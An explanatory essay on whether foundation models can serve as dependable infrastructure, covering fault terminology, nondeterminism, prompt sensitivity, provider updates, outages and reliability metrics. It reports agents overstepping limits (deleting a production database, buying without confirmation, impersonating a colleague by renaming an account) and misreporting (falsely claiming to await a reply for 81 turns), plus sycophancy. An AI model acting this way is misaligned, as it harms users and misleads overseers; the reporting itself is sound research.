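# Can foundation models become dependable infrastructure?

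## Black boxes, foundation models and dependable systems

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and use as the base for many applications. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the main kind. Businesses and public services now use them for customer service, programming and paperwork. Nobody can fully explain or predict what these models do, yet organisations need the systems they depend on to behave as expected every time. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether foundation models can ever meet that standard.

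A bank's database is dependable in the sense that a clerk who asks for an account balance gets the same figure every time until a payment changes it. Suppose a shop lets a language-model agent handle refunds, and five customers send identical requests about the same product, bought on the same day. The agent approves three and refuses two. Whatever the shop's policy is, at least two of those decisions are wrong. If the agent's underlying approval rate is 60%, two customers with identical cases get the same decision only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% they would get if the shop tossed a coin for each of them.

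The shop is invented, but the behaviour is common. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a refund request as a sample test in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and recommends running each test several times because outputs vary between runs. Some real failures have been more serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database against instructions, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. It also cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

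### Model, agent and harness

A language model takes in a text and uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict words across a very large body of text. They then adapt it to particular uses with further training or written instructions. Nobody writes a rule for refunds, so if the model handles them well, it does so because of patterns that training left in the weights.

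*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such a model, on its own, a stateless text-completion engine, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. In the refund case, the harness gives the model the customer's message and the returns policy. The model outputs a request for the order record, and the harness fetches the record and adds it to the text. The loop continues until the model calls the payment tool or declines the refund.

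Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for calling something a harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. A line of ordinary code that blocks any refund above $100 would meet the last condition. Macedo regards a system without an independent check as a demonstration with no guarantee, because a model that hits an obstacle may report a success that never happened. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives such control less weight. It leaves reasoning entirely to the model, and its harness does not question the model's output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) is closer to Macedo, because its harness controls when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. The same model can therefore be part of a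 dependable system in one harness and an undependable one in another.

### Two senses of "black box"

Strictly, a black box is an opaque system, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read its inner workings as reasons for what it does. People also call a system a black box when nobody can predict what it will do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats these as separate problems: unpredictability makes a system hard to verify, while a lack of explanations makes its failures hard to diagnose and its operators reluctant to trust it.

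Processors are opaque to nearly everyone who uses them. Most programmers have never seen the circuit design of the chip that runs their code and could not follow it if they had, yet they rely on the chip to add two numbers correctly billions of times a second. Chaotic systems can be easy to understand but hard to predict. One example repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule fits on one line and involves no chance. But a small error in the starting value roughly doubles, on average, at each step, so someone who knows the start to ten decimal places can no longer forecast the value after about 33 steps.

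Comparing foundation models to processors may be too reassuring. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) reports the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. A processor is much less opaque to the engineers who designed it than to the programmer who uses it. Cynthia Rudin, whose work *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses, likewise distinguishes models that are opaque to outsiders because a company owns them from models so complex that they are opaque to everyone. Language models belong to the second group. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls them opaque in practice and in principle. Full access to the weights does not give the company that trained a model a readable explanation of why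 an agent refused a refund.

Computational reliabilism holds that people can be justified in relying on an opaque algorithm. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), the justification can come from evidence outside the algorithm: the methods and metrics used to specify, code and maintain it, and the competence of the experts involved. This is a fair description of why programmers trust processors. It applies only partly to language models, because a chip's designers had a written specification to check their work against, whereas nobody specified how a language model should handle refunds. The standard is also loose. The formulation quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* requires a process to give trustworthy results "most of the time", which an agent that is right three times in five does.

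Opacity alone does not disqualify a component, but it removes one source of evidence about how the component will behave in untested conditions. Foundation models are both opaque and unpredictable. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) points out that even in "frozen" AI systems, which no longer learn, an almost imperceptible change in the input can produce an abrupt change in the output if the training data did not represent the real problem well. Interpretability research addresses the opacity by trying to make the weights readable, but it would help with prediction only to the extent that people could use its findings to forecast behaviour.

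### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers developed a vocabulary for undependable systems long before language models existed. The version in general use comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The paper also gives a working criterion, which is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can meet this criterion even if it sometimes fails, as every real system does.

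A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the shop's files hold an outdated returns policy beside the current one. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until a request makes the harness fetch the old page. The agent's context now contains a wrong return period, which is an error. If a date check in the harness stops the payment, no failure occurs. If the refund is paid, the refund service has failed, and its failure becomes a fault for the accounting system that receives the transaction. A service can also fail while following its written specification exactly, if the specification did not describe what the service was for.

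*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) applies these terms to agents. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the agent's decision to rename its account when it should have searched the directory. The error was a false entry in the agent's working state, which recorded that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

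Wang and colleagues explain that some standard remedies also work poorly for agents. Payment software makes retries safe by giving each request a key, so that a second copy with the same key has no effect. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the key may no longer match and the customer may get two refunds. An integrity check can confirm that a stored sentence is intact, but it can't detect that the sentence was false to begin with. Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier point does not return money that has already left the account.

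Avižienis and colleagues divide dependability into five attributes. The right-hand column applies each to the refund service.

| Attribute | Definition | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The agent can handle a request when a customer writes |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | Its decisions stay correct, request after request |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences | No mistake costs vastly more than the service is worth |
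| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations | Order records change only as they should |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo changes and repairs | Staff can alter the return period without breaking the rest |

The qualities that make a system dependable can conflict. An agent that halts whenever a case looks odd is safe but leaves customers waiting. Reliability also differs from consistency, since an agent that refuses every valid request is perfectly consistent. It differs from capability too. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose twelve metrics of reliability, observe that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one very reliable within its limits.

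Conventional software isn't perfectly repeatable either. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when engineers cannot systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it, and they judge that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive. The refund agent presents the same difficulty during normal work, on requests that look identical.

### What makes something infrastructure

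A component becomes infrastructure when it has a stable contract, is available, has known failure modes, and can be used by people who don't know how it works. Mains electricity is a familiar example. The supplier commits to a voltage and a frequency within stated tolerances, and power is nearly always available. Hospitals buy generators because they know what a power cut is like. Most ward staff use electricity without being able to explain how the grid works.

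A dependable system need not be free of faults. Processor manufacturers find design faults after production has started, often throughout a chip's life, and publish them as "errata" in updates to the specification. The required level of availability is also a choice, and a higher level costs more. Avižienis and colleagues describe a planned American air traffic control system whose original requirements allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, roughly 99.99999% availability. A 1994 contract relaxed this to five minutes a year, or about 99.999%, but the project still failed, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

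It is useful for a system to fail only in ways its specification describes. A fail-halt system, for example, stops when it fails instead of sending out wrong values. It also matters whether the system signals the failure. A database that cannot reach its disk returns an error message, whereas a foundation model words a mistaken refund decision as fluently as a correct one. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends only on whether the reservation exists in the database.

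Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and this acceptance is what lets users ignore the insides of a component. They suggest gauging a system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures. A shop that pays every refund the agent approves trusts it completely, but if the shop refers large refunds to a member of staff, it trusts the agent less and needs less from it.

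Of these four properties, foundation models do well on ease of use and can do well on uptime. Availability in the strict sense requires more than uptime, because the system must be ready to deliver *correct* service. Foundation models are weakest on the contract and on failure modes. A provider's documentation specifies the format of a call to the model but not what the model will decide about a refund, and it is hard to write a specification that does.

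### Where the question comes from

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term and already raised the worry about dependability, organising its case around emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit construction. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability its developers had neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. Homogenization means that a growing number of applications depend on the same few models. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, and Google Search was using one of these, BERT, among its signals.

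Improvements and flaws in a shared model both reach every application built on it. Bommasani and colleagues (2021) warned of single points of failure, and they chose the word "foundation" partly because a badly built one is a recipe for disaster. They could not tell whether this one was trustworthy. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gave an economic reason to expect more sharing, which is that the models cost so much to build that they pay off only through repeated use. If a hundred shops use one model to handle refunds, a customer whose writing style it misreads may be refused by all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate components fail together.

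*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers can forecast a model's loss before training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text on average, and it falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and weights. Particular abilities did not improve as smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model reached 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average of a season is easier to forecast than a given day. Inputs and outputs were also open-ended. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

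Those models are long obsolete. The addition figures also concern what a larger model will be able to do, whereas the shop wants to know what its present model will do with the next request. Both questions arise when a provider replaces the model underneath an application. Average performance may rise as forecast, but the new model may also handle one type of refund differently, though no one intended the change.

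There are four competing answers to whether foundation models can become dependable. Some people expect more capable models to make too few mistakes to matter. Others expect reliability to come from engineering around the model, through harnesses that check, limit and correct its output. A third, more pessimistic group thinks these models will never offer the guarantees that infrastructure needs, because they learn their behaviour from examples and generate their answers by probability. A fourth group expects reliability to arrive slowly, one use at a time, as people learn where each system fails and how serious the failures are.

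## Why the same request can get a different answer, or none

An agent can approve three of five identical refund requests even when nothing is broken, because software picks a language model's words partly at random. Answers also vary with the arithmetic on the provider's servers, small differences in how customers write, and changes the provider makes to the model or the software around it. Sometimes the service is down and no answer comes.

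### Random choice of words

The probabilities for the next word come from scores, one for each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. A setting called temperature controls how the software turns the scores into probabilities, and so how random its draw is. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the refund agent's next token must be either "approve" or "refuse", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Approval is then 1.5 times as probable as refusal. At a temperature of *T*, this ratio is raised to the power 1/*T*. At 0.5 it becomes 1.5², or 2.25, so the agent approves 69% of the time. At 0.25 the agent approves about 84% of the time, and at 2 only 55%. As the temperature approaches zero, the approval rate approaches 100%. When the temperature is set to exactly zero,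 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Providers also remove the least probable words from the list. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the method used for Claude, top-p sampling. The software chooses only from the most probable words, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This keeps nonsense out of the text, but the refund decision can still vary because "approve" and "refuse" are both far too probable to be removed.

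An early draw affects everything that follows because the model continues from its own earlier words. Even if the top token has a 99% probability at every step, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of consisting entirely of top tokens (0.99¹⁰⁰). Most differences are harmless, such as "of course" in place of "certainly". But an agent that writes out its reasoning before deciding may start from a different fact in the customer's letter and reach a different decision.

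### Arithmetic at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so the same request should produce the same text every time. It often does not, even when people run the model on their own hardware. Horace He traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding then makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. If it adds another 4, it stores 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Horace He took eight numbers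 that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

He showed that parallel processing, which many engineers blamed, is mostly not why the order of addition changes between two identical requests. A graphics processor splits its work among many cores, and if the cores added their results to a running total as they finished, the order would depend on which core was fastest. But the calculations that turn a prompt into the next token rarely add numbers in order of arrival, because programmers found ways to avoid it with little loss of speed. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit.

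The order changes because of the other customers. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, the software can give each core a whole sum to work out from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits one sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. The order of the additions is now different, and so is the rounding. In one test He multiplied the same row of numbers by the same matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. (The inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so single products could reach a million.)

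The server is therefore deterministic only in the sense that the same set of requests, arriving together, gives the same set of answers. A customer controls only one request in the set and can't see the rest.

A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, because the top token is well ahead of the second. It matters when the two are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

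Both versions are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment used a single prompt and counted different texts without checking how many contained different facts, so it does not show how often a refund decision would change. Rounding should not change the decision on a clear-cut refund. But when approval and refusal are nearly tied, the number of other people using the service at that moment could determine the decision.

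Thinking Machines Lab also built a fix that makes the order of additions independent of the batch size. The company had to rewrite the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers. The hardest was attention, which combines information from earlier parts of the text. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of groups when the server is busier. The new version always uses groups of 256, with any remainder in the last group, however many cores are free. With the fix, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

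The fix slowed responses. On a smaller model, one graphics processor took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention step cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into making it faster, so this is an early figure. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis, and LMSYS built on the fix in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

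Anyone who runs their own model can get repeatable output if they accept slower answers. The output stays repeatable only while the hardware and software stay the same, because another processor or version of the numerical library may round differently. A business that buys answers from a provider can't install the fix that makes output repeatable, so it has to accept whatever the provider runs.

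### Small changes in wording

Customers word the same request differently. One writes "I'd like my money back" and another "Please refund this order", and the shop wants the same decision for both. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on differences of roughly this size.

They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a short program can check, such as "at least 400 words". For each prompt they produced nine "cousins". Three rephrased the original, and three added a compatible requirement. The last three either changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or set a different task with the same requirement. Their measure, reliable@10, counted a prompt as passed only if the model satisfied the original and all nine cousins.

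| Model | Original prompts passed | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models, and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest relative drop. Stronger models exist now, and Dong and colleagues found that newer models generally did better, so the scores are out of date and the gap between the columns is more informative.

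Some of the gap would appear even if the cousins were no harder than the originals, because ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher, so its failures cluster on certain tasks. The same calculation for GPT-3.5-turbo gives less than 1%, but its actual score was 27.9%. Clustering helps a business because staff can learn which kinds of request cause trouble and handle those themselves.

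Rephrasing alone also lowered performance less than you would expect from the headline figures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased versions 90.4% of the time. Extra requirements and altered details lowered performance more, but they also change the task slightly. The refund agent faces both kinds of difference, because customers use different words and mention irrelevant things such as a birthday or a delayed train.

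Dong and colleagues made even smaller changes in a pilot experiment. They took 48 prompts with a word limit, varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, and gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3-8B, another small model. Moving from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words made many of the tests fail even though the second limit is more generous, which a user could not have predicted from reading the instruction.

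Dong and colleagues asked two of the models they tested to rate their own confidence in following a prompt, and the ratings distinguished successes from failures barely better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues test agents for the same sensitivity to rewording.

Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, reasoning that it makes results reproducible. An experiment by He suggests that this is only roughly true on a shared server. Still, random sampling cannot explain most of the failures in Dong and colleagues' tests, so making a model deterministic would not remove this kind of variation.

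### Changes behind the same name

The same request, sent with the same settings in March and in May, may reach different systems. Providers update their models, the servers that run them and the harnesses around them, often without changing the product's name.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025 with one that was markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

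The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

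A firm whose staff drafted replies to angry customers in ChatGPT would have had a different assistant that weekend, without notice and without changing anything itself. An average quality score would not have revealed the problem either, since OpenAI's own scores were favourable.

Answers can get worse even when the model hasn't changed. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded some of Claude's answers. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long documents. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.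 Users who reached a wrong server were likely to be sent back to it, so some customers had repeated problems while others noticed none.

The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third involved the same kind of arithmetic as He's experiment. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that one of its systems sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation used different precision and ranked different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results, but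 only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the bug was a dormant and elusive fault.

Anthropic says it never lowers its models' quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is compatible with He's findings, since a change in batch size normally changes the rounding without making it worse. The third bug is an exception, because a change in batch size could trigger a real defect.

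Anthropic took weeks to find all this. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Random output makes faults harder to detect, because an engineer can't tell from a handful of bad answers whether a component has broken or is just varying as usual.

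Something similar happened the next spring in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes made in March and April 2026, none of which affected customers who called the models directly. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the program faster. It then had the program delete the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming quicker and cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it was doing what it was doing. The last change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from the instruction, but it later lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader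 set. Anthropic then removed the instruction, which had been in use for four days.

Customers can partly protect themselves by version pinning, which means requesting one dated copy of a model, called a snapshot, instead of whatever the provider currently serves under that name. OpenAI's Scale Tier lets large customers buy reserved capacity for one specific snapshot, for at least 30 days at a time. Pinning would have protected a customer's application from an unannounced update like the one in April 2025, but not from the 2025 server bugs, which affected particular named models. A snapshot also lasts only as long as the provider keeps running it, after which the customer has to test a replacement.

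### Outages and withdrawals

Providers publish figures for how much of the time their services are up. The table converts them into hours of downtime per 90 days.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
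| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

An API is the connection through which a customer's software calls a model. The figures come from the companies' status pages. Anthropic's service improved on all these counts between June and August, although from a low level for something that other businesses build on. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because the periods differ and OpenAI warns that it averages over all customers, models and types of error. An individual customer may therefore have had much worse service than 99.99% implies.

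Some contracts promise a minimum uptime. OpenAI commits to 99.9% for its Scale Tier, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and refunds 10% of the month's charge for those models if uptime falls below 99.9%, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that advises Microsoft's customers. If measured in the same way, uptime of 99.46% would mean more than five times the downtime that standard allows. The 1994 air traffic control contract allowed five minutes of downtime a year, about a hundredth of what 99.9% allows.

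A refund of 10% is small compensation for a shop that could not serve its customers for a morning. The Azure commitment also measures only whether the service answered, as Redress Compliance points out, so slow or wrong answers do not count as downtime. By that measure, a server that inserted Thai characters into an English reply was up. Engineers define availability as readiness for *correct* service. Availability in that sense must be lower than any of the percentages in the table, and none of these providers publishes a figure for it.

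Averages also don't show when several products fail together. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records a 78-minute fault on 28 April 2026 that affected the chat site, the API, Claude Code and the separate service for government at the same time. *OpenAI Outage History*, from the outside tracking site Pingoru, shows 42 minutes of elevated errors on 9 November across 14 parts of OpenAI's API, including the login. A business that keeps one Claude or GPT product as a backup for another from the same company may lose both at once.

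Agents can also stop when scheduled tasks don't run or connections to other services fail. During an outage on 13 November 2026, some tasks that customers had scheduled with Anthropic ran more than two hours late, and others never ran. A refund agent that works through a queue every night would have left part of it unprocessed. In the same week, a fault at Microsoft cut Claude off from many customers' e-mail and calendars for about a day. The model was working, but an agent that needed to read a customer's e-mail through that connection could not proceed.

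The shop can switch to a second provider when the first one fails. This improves availability, but the second model will decide some refunds differently and may share some of the first one's mistakes. The shop has to test its instructions on both models and repeat the tests whenever either company changes something.

Companies also withdraw models deliberately. When OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update, people who preferred the new version lost it along with those who had complained. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after its launch in 2026, but the model was back in service by August, when Anthropic's status page listed errors on it. By November the page also listed Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a shop that had adjusted its refund instructions to Fable 5 in August now had two successors to test.

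A withdrawal is harder to plan for than an outage. An outage usually ends within hours, and the same model comes back. After a withdrawal, the customer may have to move permanently to another model, at a time the provider chooses.

### Determinism and reliability

Making the model deterministic would not solve all of these problems, because a deterministic model can be wrong every time. He's work shows that a fixed model on fixed equipment can be made to give identical decisions on identical requests. But suppose the refund agent has a 60% probability of approving a request that the shop's policy requires it to refuse. At a temperature of 1, the agent correctly refuses in 40% of runs, but at temperature zero it wrongly approves the request every time.

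A deterministic model gives the same answer to identical requests, but its answer can still change when the wording changes slightly. The model that passed with a limit of "at most 600" words and failed with a limit of 610 could give the same two results on every run. Since hardly any two customers write the same words, a guarantee that covers only identical text protects very few of them.

Reliable systems can also contain chance. Software that creates encryption keys needs very large prime numbers, and it commonly checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers. A single round lets a non-prime through with a probability of at most one in four. Twenty rounds with fresh random numbers reduce this to at most one in 4²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. People can rely on the result, even though each run does different arithmetic, because mathematicians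 have proved the one-in-four bound for every non-prime and because the rounds are independent. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model's mistakes, and if the refund agent misread a question, asking it twenty times would mostly produce the same mistake.

Repeatable output is still worth having in some cases. If an engineer can reproduce a mistaken refund, she can look for the cause, change an instruction and see whether the result changes. She can also compare two versions of a model without wondering whether they differ by chance. To find out how often the agent makes mistakes, though, she needs to test the agent on many different requests with known correct answers.

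## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Testing an agent on many requests with known answers gives the shop a mean success rate, which is all that most published agent results report. This rate doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on the same request, or whether anyone can tell in advance which requests it will get wrong. It also counts all failures equally, whether the agent misfiles a document or deletes a database.

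Suppose two agents both decide 60% of refund requests correctly. Agent A always gets the same 60% right, while agent B has a 60% chance of getting any request right each time it runs. Staff can take over the kinds of request that agent A gets wrong, but they can't do the same for agent B because it is equally likely to be wrong on every kind.

Researchers can tell the two apart by running each task several times. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

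pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) averages these values over its tasks. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)² for each task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
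| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B is better for a programmer who can run a test suite on five attempts and keep one that passes. The shop pays each refund once and needs every one to be correct, so pass^k matters more to it. If five customers send the same request, agent B decides all five correctly only 8% of the time.

If an agent's outcome consistency is *C*, the chance that two runs of a task end the same way is (1 + *C*)/2. For agent B this is 52%, the figure given at the start for the two identical refund requests.

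Nobody knows *p* exactly, so testers use the share of successes in a few runs, and this inflates the score. With *K* runs, the expected measured consistency is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

For agent B and five runs, this comes to 0.04 + 0.19, or about 0.23, nearly six times the true value. An agent that tossed a coin would score 0.20 on average, because a few tosses rarely split evenly. If five runs give an average score of *C*, the value corrected for this bias is (5*C* − 1)/4.

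### Twelve metrics

The fullest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy is by Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, who presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

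| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions |
| | Action order | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
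| | Environment | Accuracy with renamed fields or new date formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
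| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity when it does break one |

The difference between action types and action order matters mainly to auditors. Suppose the refund agent looks up the purchase, checks the policy and then pays. On the next run, it checks the policy first, then looks up the purchase and pays. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on types. Turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps, so they score only 0.33 on order.

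Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. To measure calibration, testers sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence. If group *j* has *n*ⱼ of the *N* tasks, an average confidence of *c*ⱼ and a success rate of *s*ⱼ, then

calibration = 1 − Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) |*s*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

An agent that decides 60% of requests correctly and reports 60% confidence in every decision has perfect calibration. But because its reports are all the same, staff can't use them to choose which decisions to review. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The agent that always reports 60% scores 0.76, while one that reported 100% for every correct decision and 0% for every wrong one would score 1.

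The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has a score of its own:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, that 1% would lower the total by only 0.0025, even though aviation aims for one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The researchers therefore advise organisations to treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. The separate score still hides rare disasters, though to a lesser extent, since an agent that breaks a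 minor rule in 4% of tasks, at a severity of 0.25, also scores 0.99.

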